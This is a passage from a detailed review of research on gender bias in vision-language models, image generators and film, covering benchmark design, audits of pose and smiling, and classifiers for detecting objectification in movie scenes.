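In VLStereoSet, one of two scene-based benchmarks that did badly, the model chooses between captions, and the score is how often it picks the stereotypical one. Without a picture, the models chose the stereotypical caption about 50–60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Adding the picture lowered that rate by only about 5 percentage points for three models and 15 for a fourth. The score therefore depended mainly on the wording of the captions.

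In PATA, which pairs photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene with flattering and offensive captions, the models were no more accurate with the picture than without it, and were sometimes less accurate. Sasse and colleagues also point out that the models were almost perfectly fair when they had only the text. That is weaker evidence than the lack of improvement in accuracy, because a model without the picture has little opportunity to treat women and men differently.

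They found portrait collections more useful and got mixed results from VisoGender, where only the two-person photographs were still very informative. Several benchmarks were also missing pictures because of broken links. Running a benchmark with all its pictures removed takes little effort and would have exposed the main flaw before anyone relied on the scores.

### Repairs from 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to keep the background from affecting their results. In a 2026 study, Hirota and colleagues presented each photograph as a picture of the user. To check whether the setting still mattered, they compared the words InternVL3-14B used for close-up faces with those it used for full scenes from COCO. The model's vocabulary differed less between the two when it wrote a story about an imaginary person than when it described the photograph. This is expected, because a description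 has to mention the surroundings. The check also can't separate the effect of the face from that of hair or make-up.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes training a gender classifier to rely on the person, using COCO's outlines of people to mark every pixel outside the person as irrelevant. But a classifier that completely ignored the background could still rely on pose and outline. In Meister's test, a classifier given only silhouettes reached an AUC of 74.8%.

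The most thorough fix is to edit the face and leave the rest of the photograph alone. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups. The versions kept the same clothes, pose, lighting and background. The edits changed the face region about six times as much as the rest of the picture.

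The gender differences remained. When models chose a salary band from a single picture, they gave the male versions higher salaries on average. For education, some models favoured the female versions and others the male ones. A male face on a body photographed as a woman's might look odd, so the researchers also checked only the versions whose gender matched the original. The salary gap for those versions was 11.2%, compared with 12.9% overall.

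In another task, models usually picked the male version as the higher earner. This is weaker evidence of the models' own bias, because they were instructed to approximate how people might judge others, even if that meant using stereotypes.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much the setting matters by comparing their pictures with the uncontrolled photographs in VisBias. They measured how much Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for each gender differed from its answers overall, where 0 means no difference.

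| Question | VisBias, women | Edited faces, women | VisBias, men | Edited faces, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Education | 4.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

The differences are smaller when the setting is held constant, as expected from the causal diagram. But the two sets also contain different people and occupations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of setting.

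By editing only the face, researchers can measure how a model responds to a woman's or a man's face in a fixed scene, but they can't detect bias in the staging. To do that, they would need to show the same woman closer or farther away, sitting or standing, and have viewers judge each version.

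## Pose, expression and staging in AI-generated pictures

An image generator can produce two versions of a scene from requests that differ only in gender. Photograph collections rarely contain such pairs. A generator can also produce a set with equal numbers of women and men. Counting the people in such a set reveals no bias, so any bias must be in how they are portrayed.

### The DALL-E 2 audit

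*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), by Luhang Sun and colleagues, audited 15,300 pictures that DALL-E 2 made for 153 occupations. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022 and has long since replaced it, so the results describe an old generator.

The researchers assessed presence by comparing the pictures with labour statistics from 2021. DALL-E 2 underrepresented women in male-dominated occupations and overrepresented them in female-dominated ones. To assess portrayal, the researchers examined smiles and head pitch, the angle at which a head tips up or down. More women than men had smiling faces and lowered heads, particularly in female-dominated occupations.

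Of the two benchmarks, only Google Images could be used to assess portrayal, because labour statistics don't record facial expressions such as smiling. Both kinds of bias were more pronounced in DALL-E 2 than in Google's results, which suggests that the generator did more than reproduce what a web search returns. But Google Images shows a ranked selection of pictures, not DALL-E 2's training data, so the comparison can't show where the extra bias came from.

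### Measuring smiles and head angles

Software for measuring head pose usually locates points on the face, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and calculates angles from them. To measure pitch, for example, Chakraborty and colleagues divided the vertical distance between the nose and the ears by the distance between the eyes. When someone bows their head, the nose drops relative to the ears.

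Recording only whether someone smiles can miss gender differences in expression. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, had planned to use this measure on portraits of women and men that they requested from three generators in March and April 2025. Everyone smiled in the DALL-E 3 portraits, so the measure would have shown no difference between women and men there. In Stable Diffusion's portraits, 97% of people smiled, while only two people did in Midjourney's.

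They therefore measured how broad each smile was by drawing a triangle between the corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaging the two angles at the corners. Among smiling faces, the average was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen smiling woman has a broader smile than a randomly chosen smiling man about 71% of the time.

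Weinmann and colleagues also measured face size and how far each head tilted sideways. To count how often each gender appeared, they generated separate portraits with prompts that didn't mention gender, 64 for each pairing of generator and prompt.

| Generator | Women, prompt "person" | Women, prompt "competent person" | Men's faces larger | Women's heads tilted further sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
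| DALL-E 3 | 48% | 28% | Yes, the largest gap | Yes, the largest gap |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 0% | No difference | Yes, slightly |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 42% | Yes | No significant difference |

DALL-E 3 came closest to an even gender split for the prompt "person", yet it had the largest gender differences in face size and head tilt. An auditor who looked only at the share of women would have ranked it the fairest of the three.

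The face measure compares the face with the whole picture, which made the results for films hard to interpret. It is safer for portraits. The researchers measured 30 by hand, and the results correlated strongly (0.87) with the standard face-ism index.

Pictures of people at work show a much larger difference in smiling. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, examined such pictures from the generators DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Of the 192 women, 72.9% were smiling, compared with 29.5% of the 410 men. The researchers interpret the smiles as making women seem friendly, cooperative and submissive. Part of the gap could come from the jobs, if the generators put more women in roles where anyone would be expected to smile, such as receptionist.

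The prompt also affects how often people smile. Only 27.6% of the men in the DALL-E 3 workplace pictures smiled, while every man in Weinmann's DALL-E 3 portraits did. Smiling rates from audits that used different prompts therefore aren't comparable, even for the same generator.

### Changing one word in the prompt

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. If a researcher keeps the seed and changes one word of the prompt, any difference between the two pictures comes from that word.

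Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, applied this to three early versions of Stable Diffusion. They:

1. collected captions that mention a "person" or "people" but no gender, and added sentences about professions written by ChatGPT;
2. made a feminine and a masculine copy of each, for example by replacing "person" with "woman" or "man";
3. generated all three pictures from the same noise;
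4. measured whether the neutral picture was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one.

The neutral pictures were consistently more similar to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones. In one test of version 2.1, the average similarity was 0.566 between neutral and masculine pictures and 0.527 between neutral and feminine ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. This could simply be because neutral prompts often produced men, and pictures of men tend to resemble each other.

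The results for objects are more informative. Objects named in the prompt appeared in similar patterns whatever the gender, but objects not mentioned in the prompt appeared at different rates for women and men. In pictures from gender-neutral prompts, the combinations of objects were again closer to the masculine ones. In one example, changing the gender word in the prompt also changed the musical instrument in the picture. Wu and colleagues don't treat every such difference as harmful. They suggest that associating women with dresses may be acceptable, while associating them with kitchens might not be.

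Chakraborty and colleagues used the same approach to study what people in pictures are doing. They generated 50 pairs of pictures for each of 20 occupations with each of four generators released between 2022 and 2024. The prompts asked for a realistic photograph of a man or a woman working in the occupation, so that men and women would appear equally often.

All four generators more often showed men busy with a task and looking down at it, and more often showed women posing, doing nothing or in a portrait-style shot. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose or a gavel. They also more often had watches and glasses, which no prompt had mentioned. One generator, PixArt-Σ, showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, although no prompt mentioned age.

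The generators differed much more in which occupations had the largest gaps. The correlation between their rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, so an audit of one generator is a poor guide to the gaps in another.

To separate the effect of the job from the effect of gender, the researchers also requested plain pictures of "a man" and "a woman". The gaps in activity and head angle disappeared, and the researchers concluded that naming a role creates those gaps. The disappearance is partly a result of the test's design, because people in plain portraits aren't working and have no task to look down at. Stronger evidence comes from a combined measure of pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects, which showed larger gender gaps in occupations with fewer women. This trend was significant in three of the four generators.

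Staging also forms earlier than expression. The difference in layout between the man's and the woman's picture reached 80% of its final size within roughly the first 10–25% of the steps. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore had each generator follow the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions during the early steps and then switch to the requested gender. This removed 79–97% of the gap on the combined measure. But the gap on a second combined measure, covering expression, clothing and jewellery, which form later, fell by only 13–28%, so a generator can show a woman working and still make her smile more than the man. The difference in jewellery even grew slightly in every generator.

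The correction increased the share of women performing a task by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the generator, and reduced the share of men doing so by 2 to 6 points.

### Does a lowered head look submissive?

In Chakraborty's pictures, a lowered head often means that someone is busy, not submissive as Goffman's ritualisation of subordination might suggest. A surgeon bends over a patient and a chef looks at the plate, while the person posing looks up at the camera. On this reading, the women's raised heads are stereotypical, which is the reverse of the DALL-E 2 result.

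The two audits aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues inferred gender from the finished pictures, while Chakraborty and colleagues specified it in the prompt and compared women and men in the same job. If a generator draws women mainly in jobs that involve looking down at a desk or a patient, women's heads will tilt further down on average, even if it poses women and men the same way within each job. The DALL-E 2 effect is concentrated in female-dominated occupations, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

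Weinmann and colleagues cite better evidence from viewers for smiles than for head tilt. Their evidence on smiles includes research in which people judged unsmiling faces as more dominant than smiling ones. For head tilt, they cite Goffman's argument and a study of paintings from the 14th to the 20th century. That study shows how artists posed women, but not how viewers respond.

Chakraborty and colleagues cite Weinmann's study as confirming the DALL-E 2 pattern of smiling women with lowered heads, but it confirms only the smiling. For head position, the study concerns sideways tilt, and a head can lean towards one shoulder without pointing down.

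Camera height is another possible explanation. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) discusses the possibility that a camera set for the average man's height photographs more women at an angle. Seen from slightly above, a shorter woman looking straight ahead appears to have lowered her head. A generator trained on such photographs could reproduce the angle without any difference in posture. The measuring software may also add errors. In the same paper, a manual check of some photographs suggested that Microsoft's face service measured head pitch more accurately than Amazon's.

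Chakraborty and colleagues compared Gemini's descriptions of lowered heads with the head angle calculated from points on the body. The two agreed well on individual pictures (AUC 0.92), but less well on which combinations of occupation and generator had the largest gender gaps (rank correlation 0.43). The team also used torso angle to measure how far people leaned over their work, but dropped it as evidence because it barely agreed with the descriptions. The hips were outside the frame in a third of the pictures.

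Head angle is useful evidence of a difference in portrayal, but its meaning depends on what the person is looking at. To establish that an angle looks submissive, researchers would need to show viewers the same figure with only the up-or-down tilt of the head changed, and repeat the test with the figure at work and posing.

### Two people in one picture

A picture of one person can't show who leads and who assists. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 to put two people in one scene, one in a stereotypically male occupation and one in a stereotypically female occupation. A typical prompt described a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. They combined 20 occupations of each kind, in both left-right orders, to make 800 prompts.

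Three people judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine, and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.9). The stereotype score is the percentage of figures whose gender matches the stereotype minus the percentage whose gender doesn't. It is 100 if every figure matches and 0 if half do. Wan and Chang also tested organisational power by pairing, for example, an accounting manager with an assistant. The percentages of matching figures below are calculated from their scores.

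| Figure | Stereotypical gender | Match when alone | Match when in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female occupation | Woman | 75% | 73% |
| Stereotypically male occupation | Man | 35% | 75% |
| Low-power role | Woman | 69% | 59% |
| High-power role | Man | 36% | 60% |

The overall score for occupations rose from 10 for single figures to 47 for pairs. When DALL-E 3 drew one person, it drew a woman in most of the pictures for both kinds of occupation. A score of 50 for one kind therefore partly cancelled out a score of −30 for the other, so the low overall score doesn't mean that DALL-E 3 ignored gender. Adding a second person had the largest effect on stereotypically male occupations, where the share of men more than doubled. The single-person results are less certain than the results for pairs because they come from only three pictures per occupation.

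The power results are more mixed. In paired scenes, bosses became much more likely to be men, but assistants and other low-power figures became less likely to be women.

Wan and Chang then added a sentence to the prompt saying that people could hold either role regardless of gender. This changed the power score from 19 to −11, a smaller imbalance in the opposite direction. They got better results by having a GPT-4 model with vision review a batch of pictures and suggest changes to the prompt, which reduced the occupation score to 2 and the power score to 5.

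This procedure measures which gender gets which role, but not how the pair is staged. The prompt specifies who stands on the left, and the annotators didn't record whether the CEO stood over a seated assistant. The CEOs could be evenly split between men and women while only the men were shown standing, and the annotations would not reveal it.

Even judging gender proved difficult to automate. BLIP is a model that answers questions about pictures, and its answers agreed well with people's for single figures but hardly at all for pairs. FairFace, a dedicated face classifier, did much better.

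### Thirteen generators and one yes/no question

Audits of newer commercial generators can be large and fast, but many still only count who appears. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) extends this kind of audit from occupations to everyday situations. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* covers generators sold in summer 2025, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4.

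Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, used a testing tool from his own company, Aymara. The tool generated 75 prompts in gender-neutral language, 25 each for stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral professions. The generators produced 965 pictures, and Amazon's two models refused the other ten requests. A language model in the same tool then judged whether the person doing the job was a man, and gave a confidence score and an explanation. Contreras doesn't name the judging model.

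To check the judge, one person rated 140 of the pictures and agreed with it on 135 (Cohen's kappa 0.92). Most disagreements were about figures with ambiguous cues, such as an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess. This is good evidence that the judge can identify apparent gender in clear pictures of one person. Because only one person rated the pictures, the check doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other about the unclear ones.

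Overall, 61% of the pictures showed men, but the share was 93% for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. An overall count can hide large differences, as the results for four of the generators show.

| Generator | Men, all pictures | Men, stereotypically male professions | Men, neutral professions | Men, stereotypically female professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
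| Runway Gen-4 | 46.7% | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 48.6% | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 66.7% | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Recraft V3 | 73.3% | 100% | 96% | 24% |

Gen-4 shows nearly equal numbers of women and men overall, but it separates them almost completely by profession. Nova Canvas looks best when the count is split by type of profession, and Contreras reports no significant difference between its results for stereotypically male and female professions. But the gap is still 26.5 percentage points, and with about 25 pictures of each type, the test could easily miss a real difference.

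A perfect score on this evaluation would show only that men and women appear equally often. The prompts asked for people actively engaged in their jobs, so the pictures could also have shown who was working and who was posing. The judge's question doesn't cover this difference, so a man plating a dish and a man smiling at the camera with folded arms each count as one male chef.

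## Objectification in film shots

In a film, how a character appears also depends on camera movement and shot order, which no single picture captures. A scene might open on a man's face and cut to a woman's shoes before the camera moves slowly up her body. Each frame could pass as an ordinary picture of a man or a woman, but the sequence makes the audience look at her from his point of view.

In a 1975 essay, the film theorist Laura Mulvey called this way of filming the "male gaze". She described it through the relations between the camera and the characters, among the characters, and between the spectator and the characters. Some later definitions start from the director's gender, while the critic Iris Brey considers only what the film shows. *Visual Objectification in Films* (Tores, Sassatelli and colleagues, 2024) follows Brey and turns the idea into a computer task: detecting whether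 a clip portrays a character as an object of desire rather than a subject.

### From the male gaze to a codebook

The team, which included media scholars, took five components of objectification from film studies and psychology:

- the male gaze in a narrow sense, meaning a man's point of view on a woman;
- sexualisation;
- surveillance of the female body;
- female inaction or male possession;
- infantilism or animalisation, meaning likening a woman to a child or an animal.

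They then listed ways in which films produce these effects and grouped them into eight visual concepts that annotators could mark.

| Concept | What annotators look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of shot | Framing or camera movement that suggests a man looking at a woman | A close-up of a man's face, then a movement up a woman's body |
| Look | Secret watching, or a gaze that the other person doesn't return | A woman looks at a man who doesn't look back |
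| Body | Actual or suggested nudity, or sexually suggestive body parts | A silhouette behind a shower curtain |
| Posture | Seduction, sexuality, inaction, submission or dependence | A woman leans on a man |
| Clothing | Wet, transparent, impractical, childish or colour-coded clothes | Pumps worn for running |
| Appearance | Looks that don't fit the situation or the character's life | Perfect make-up on waking |
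| Expression of emotion | Emotion restrained or exaggerated according to gender | A hysterical woman |
| Activity | Domestic work | A character who is constantly in the kitchen |

Posture overlaps with Goffman's ritualisation of subordination, but type of shot and look have no close equivalent in his categories.

Several entries apply only to women. For example, the list includes an older woman in childish clothes but not an older man dressed the same way. This makes sense for a theory about how films treat women, but a researcher can't simply count the marks for each gender and call the difference bias, because part of that difference would come from the list.

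Other researchers have used different signs. *Exploring Gaze Dynamics in VR Film Education* (2025) classifies a shot as male gaze if it has at least two of three features: emphasis on the body or action, high-contrast directional lighting, and dynamic camera work. It treats prolonged close-ups in pastel light as a sign of a female gaze. A tracking shot of a male dancer could therefore count as male gaze in that study but contain nothing objectifying by the criteria of Tores and colleagues.

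### Hard negatives

Annotators also gave each scene one of four levels. *Easy Negative* means nothing in the scene suggests objectification. *Hard Negative* means the scene contains at least one element from the list but doesn't have an objectifying effect. *Not Sure* means the scene suggests objectification without quite fitting the definition, and *Sure* means the elements are present and have an objectifying effect.

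A hard negative might be a scene in which a woman in her underwear gets dressed while winning an argument with her flatmate. A program that has learned to flag bare skin would wrongly label the scene as objectifying. The Buxton advertisement is a similar case for stereotypes. It showed a female ballet dancer, but the ASA cleared it because of how the rest of the advertisement was staged.

### What the experts recorded

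The resulting dataset, ObyGaze12, covers 12 complete American films released between 1993 and 2014, including *Pulp Fiction*, *Juno* and *Gone Girl*. An earlier project had already divided them into 1,914 clips. Four experts annotated two of the films and met to discuss their differences. Two of the four, chosen at random, then annotated each of the other ten.

The experts chose where each scene began and ended, so the researchers transferred a rating to an existing clip if the scene overlapped at least 20% of it. If the two experts gave different levels, the clip received the higher one. At their meeting, the experts had found that most disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a scene, and they had agreed to raise the level in those cases. Taking the higher level is sensible for oversights, but when the experts really disagree, a clip can be labelled "Sure" even though only one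 of them chose that level. The number of Sure clips also depends on the overlap threshold. Raising it from 10% to 40% removes 103 of them, and the final dataset has only about 300.

Tores and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called gamma:

gamma = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A disagreement between Easy Negative and Sure counted as 1, and one between neighbouring levels as 0.3 or 0.4. Average gamma was 0.42, so the experts disagreed 58% as much as random ratings would have. Gamma rose to 0.69 when the Not Sure clips were excluded, but a program analysing a whole film can't exclude the cases experts would find doubtful in advance.

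Hard Negative clips had 1.26 concepts on average, Not Sure clips 1.71 and Sure clips 2.6. This increase appeared in each annotator's ratings, so it isn't a result of merging them. Each concept made up a similar share of the marks at all three levels. The researchers concluded that objectification comes from a combination of elements, none of which is decisive alone.

This is plausible, but the same person chose the level and the concepts, so someone already sure that a scene was objectifying may have looked harder for reasons. Tores and colleagues also cite a brain-recording experiment in which revealing clothing alone did not make people perceive someone as an object. The experimenters attributed the effect to suggestive posture, which supports the claim that clothing isn't enough more than it supports the claim that several elements are needed.

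### A high score that depends on familiar films

The team tested two video models, ViViT and X-CLIP (a version of CLIP adapted to video). They left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to separate Sure clips from negative ones, excluding the Not Sure clips. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained with | Tested with | X-CLIP | ViViT | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
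| Easy negatives | Easy negatives | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Easy negatives | All negatives | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Hard negatives | Easy negatives | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Hard negatives | All negatives | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Training with hard negatives raised X-CLIP's score from 0.66 to 0.82 when tested on the full range of negatives. This fits the idea that hard negatives stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts such as bare skin.

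However, the two scores for X-CLIP trained with hard negatives are inconsistent. Adding negatives to a test can add false positives but not true positives, so a given classifier's F1 score can only fall or stay the same. Here it rises from 0.71 to 0.82. The classifiers or the Sure clips must have differed between the two tests, so the size of the benefit from hard negatives is uncertain.

The random split of the clips is a bigger problem, because clips from the same film could be in both the training and the test data. A classifier could then score higher by recognising an actress, a set or a costume. In an appendix, Tores and colleagues repeated the test on films that were not in the training data. X-CLIP's average F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.53, with a range from 0.29 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.67 for *Juno*. The average is still well above the 0.33 for flagging every clip, but the score on a new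 film is likely to be closer to 0.53 than to 0.82.

### MObyGaze and the flag-everything baseline

The same research project then produced a larger dataset, MObyGaze, with 43 hours of footage from 20 films. Two experts annotated every film using 11 concepts, which added speech, voice and soundtrack to the visual ones. They marked 6,072 segments, but Sassatelli and Wu, two members of the project, give the total as 5,783. The difference roughly equals the number of segments rated "Not Sure", which later work seems to have left out.

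This time the main tests used only unseen films. The researchers trained on 14 films, used two to decide when to stop training and tested on the other four, repeating this until every film had been in a test set. They compared two ways of training a classifier on X-CLIP's output. One combined the whole segment into a single vector. The other divided the segment into 16 parts and used multiple-instance learning, which assumes only that a positive segment contains objectification somewhere. Multiple-instance learning worked better, probably because a long scene may include only a few objectifying shots.

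| Negative segments | Positive segments | F1, whole segment | F1, 16 parts | F1, flagging everything | AUC, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Negative | Sure | 0.372 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.719 |
| Easy Negative | Hard Negative and Sure | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.676 | 0.694 |
| Easy and Hard Negative | Sure | 0.232 | 0.397 | 0.399 | 0.645 |

The last row is the closest to what a film researcher would need, and in that row the better classifier's F1 is no higher than that of a program that flags every segment. But the classifier's AUC of 0.645 is clearly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tends to rank Sure segments above negative ones.

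Both results can be true because F1 doesn't count the negative segments that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 segments are objectifying. A program that flags every segment has an F1 of 0.40. A classifier that flags 150 of the 250 objectifying segments and 350 of the other 750 has a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1 is also 0.40. This classifier has learned something, because it flags 60% of the objectifying segments and only 47% of the others, but the 400 segments it correctly left unflagged don't enter the calculation.

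The F1 score also depends on the threshold. A low enough threshold flags everything, which gives an F1 of 0.399, so any classifier scores at least that at its best threshold. The classifier's ranking could help a researcher decide which scenes to watch first, but the classifier isn't good enough to count objectifying scenes in a film. The dataset's creators advise against using it for content filtering, regulation or censorship.

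The F1 scores of 0.82 for ObyGaze12 and 0.397 for MObyGaze are not directly comparable. Most of the drop appeared when Tores and colleagues switched to unseen films, where the score was 0.53. The remaining difference is harder to explain because several things changed at once. The ObyGaze12 classifier was trained on merged ratings, with only hard negatives as negative examples, and tested on clips with fixed boundaries. The MObyGaze classifiers learned from each expert's ratings separately, on segments that the expert had marked out. Objectifying segments were also more common in MObyGaze, which should have made a high F1 easier to reach.

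All these classifiers received the start and end of each segment. Finding the segments in continuous footage is harder. Another model, adapted from one that locates actions in video, found about 29% of the Sure segments on average when allowed as many guesses as there were segments. A guess counted if the time it shared with a segment, divided by the total time the two covered, exceeded a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. The test used only five-minute stretches that contained at least one objectifying segment, so the model would probably produce more false alarms on a whole film.

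### Training on two experts who disagree

MObyGaze compared five ways of using two experts' ratings. For this comparison, it treated both Hard Negative and Sure segments as positive, so the classifier only had to detect whether any objectifying element was present.

| Training method | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A separate classifier for each expert | 0.589 | 0.584 |
| One classifier trained on both sets of ratings as they stand | 0.498 | 0.423 |
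| Align the segments and keep the higher rating | 0.677 | 0.770 |
| Align the segments and average the error against both ratings | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| Align the segments and count only the error against the closer rating | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The last two methods keep both experts' opinions but treat disagreement differently. Suppose one expert calls a segment positive, the other calls it negative, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 that it is positive. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 against the first expert and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 against the second.

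Averaging the two errors gives 0.78, and the average is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.5. Averaging is equivalent to training on a soft label of 0.5, so the classifier learns to be uncertain where the experts disagree. Counting only the smaller error gives 0.36, which falls as the output moves towards 1. Training then moves the output further towards whichever expert's label it was already closer to.

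Keeping the higher rating gave the best F1, but this doesn't show that it best represents the experts' views. Using the higher rating labels more training segments as positive, so the classifier flags more. Compared with separate classifiers, recall rose by about a third and precision fell slightly. The best F1, 0.677, is barely above the 0.676 from flagging everything.

The researchers also used a more lenient test that counts an answer as correct if it matches either expert. F1 then rose to between 0.71 and 0.74 for the three methods that align the segments. But any answer counts as correct where the experts disagree, so even a classifier that flagged everything would score higher on this test. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers work.

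### Which concepts are hard, and for whom

To find out what X-CLIP failed to capture, Tores and colleagues looked for a direction in its vectors that corresponded to each concept. They:

1. collected clips with and without the concept, such as posture;
2. found the flat boundary that best separated the two groups of vectors;
3. used the direction at right angles to this boundary to represent the concept;
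4. scored new clips by how far their vectors pointed in that direction.

Type of shot, look, posture and appearance were the hardest to separate when the comparison clips contained other objectifying elements. These include the concepts closest to scene composition. The method only tests for linear separation, so X-CLIP's vectors may contain some of this information in a more complicated form.

The eight scores could also feed a simple classifier whose decisions a person can follow. Trained with hard negatives and tested on all negatives, it had an F1 of at most 0.38, against 0.82 for the classifier that used the full vectors. A film scholar who wanted an explanation would therefore lose most of the accuracy. Sassatelli and Wu report that a more recent concept-based model also did poorly. They point out that these methods work better for identifying birds, where a concept such as a yellow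 beak is easy to see and the concepts together largely determine the species. In film, the concepts themselves need interpretation, and together they don't fully determine the verdict.

Clothing often contributed to errors in judging the whole clip, perhaps because it is common in hard negatives. A program can easily detect a skirt, but it must also work out that the woman wearing it is gardening and that the skirt is impractical for that.

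Some of the concepts that were hard for X-CLIP were also hard for people. MObyGaze measured agreement between two experts on a scale from 0, no better than random marks, to 1, perfect agreement. They scored only 0.41 for look and 0.37 for expression of emotion, but 0.62 for posture and 0.74 for appearance, although X-CLIP had found both of those hard too. The appearance score needs some caution because the experts had by then narrowed the definition to features visible within a scene.

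To judge look, a program has to know where someone's eyes are pointing. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on this with 1,360 photographs of a person looking at one of several objects on a table. In some photographs, the person's head faced a different object, and the models tended to pick that one. In a film, such a model could miss that a man facing his colleague is watching a woman cross the room.

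A classifier can also flag the right scene for the wrong reason. *Leveraging multimodal explanatory annotations for video interpretation with Modality Specific Dataset* (2025) tests on MObyGaze whether classifiers attribute objectification to the right source, such as images or text. One classifier that received only the subtitles flagged a scene in which experts had found objectification only in the images. Training each classifier only on positive examples that contain a concept from its own source reduced such errors. A measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds improved by 6.2% for images and 63% for text. A study of camera work would need this check, because a classifier could otherwise flag the right scenes because of flirtatious dialogue.

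### Does the camera direct viewers' eyes?

The datasets record what experts think a scene does to viewers. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of where viewers look. In *Framing Perception*, Maradia, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 91 engineering students, 68 men and 23 women, at an Indian university. Each student watched two music videos from Indian films, one sexualised and one featuring Lavani, a traditional dance. The researchers marked each dancer's head, torso and lower body throughout both videos.

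In close-ups, viewers looked at the torso for an average of 1.73 seconds in the sexualised video and 0.15 seconds in the traditional one. Their eye movements were also more alike in the sexualised video. In one 12-second passage, about 12% of pairs of viewers looked at the parts of the body in a similar order, compared with about 2% in a passage of the traditional video. Even the viewers who looked least at the torso and lower body overall sometimes converged on them after a cut.

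Maradia and colleagues overstate the case when they call this strong evidence that the camera drives objectifying gaze. The videos also differed in clothing and dance style, and the researchers chose the sexualised one because an earlier group had rated it the most arousing of three. Any of these differences could draw eyes to the torso. The researchers also picked the two 12-second passages by hand from several in which viewers' gaze patterns had differed significantly.

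In a better test, researchers would film the same dance in the same costume twice and change only the framing, much as the West German experiment did with portraits and full-body photographs. They would also need to ask viewers what they thought of the dancer, because looking at her torso isn't the same as regarding her as an object, and a close-up of the torso shows little else.

### Tests of newer models

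X-CLIP and ViViT are much older than today's VLMs. The closest test of newer VLMs uses social media videos, not films. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) collected 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts. Experts labelled the sexist videos for stereotypes, denial of inequality, discrimination and objectification. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which have all since been replaced by stronger models.

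Objectification was the hardest category. On the TikTok and BitChute videos, most models had an F1 below 0.30 for it, and on the YouTube videos only a few reached about 0.50. Claude, the best model overall, scored above 0.80 for discrimination. Objectification may have been harder partly because it was rare in the collection.

The experts also struggled to agree on the objectification labels. Two teams of three labelled different halves of the videos, and their Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.49. A model can't reliably score well against labels like these. The definition of objectification used for the videos is also broader than the one for films, since it includes spoken advice that treats women as something to conquer.

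Claude's errors suggest that it had particular trouble with images. In one video, a voice tells men to adopt a cold and calculating gaze while the screen shows a hypersexualised female body. Claude recognised the stereotype in the words but tended to miss objectification that only the images conveyed. However, adding images to the transcript raised its macro-F1 across all four categories on the YouTube videos from 0.52 to 0.73, so it did make some use of them.

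The models received between two and ten still frames from each video, which could easily miss a slow camera movement up someone's body. Gemini was also given the video itself, but on the YouTube videos it had a lower macro-F1 with this input (0.55) than with still frames and a transcript (0.65).

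## Visual metaphor and symbolism

A visual metaphor presents one thing (the target) as another (the source), so that viewers transfer a property from the source to the target. A car with a cheetah's legs, for example, looks fast. The codebook for film shots covers one demeaning kind of metaphor, likening women to animals, but a picture can liken a woman to almost anything.

*Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to combine a target and a source. Suppose an artist wants to liken a woman (the target) to meat (the source). In a fusion, the two merge into one object, such as a torso that becomes a ham at the waist. In a juxtaposition, both appear separately, such as a woman and a side of beef in the same pose. In a replacement, one is missing and viewers infer it, as with a joint of meat in high heels. A program that starts by detecting people would find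 no woman to analyse in that last picture.

### Reading a woman drawn as meat

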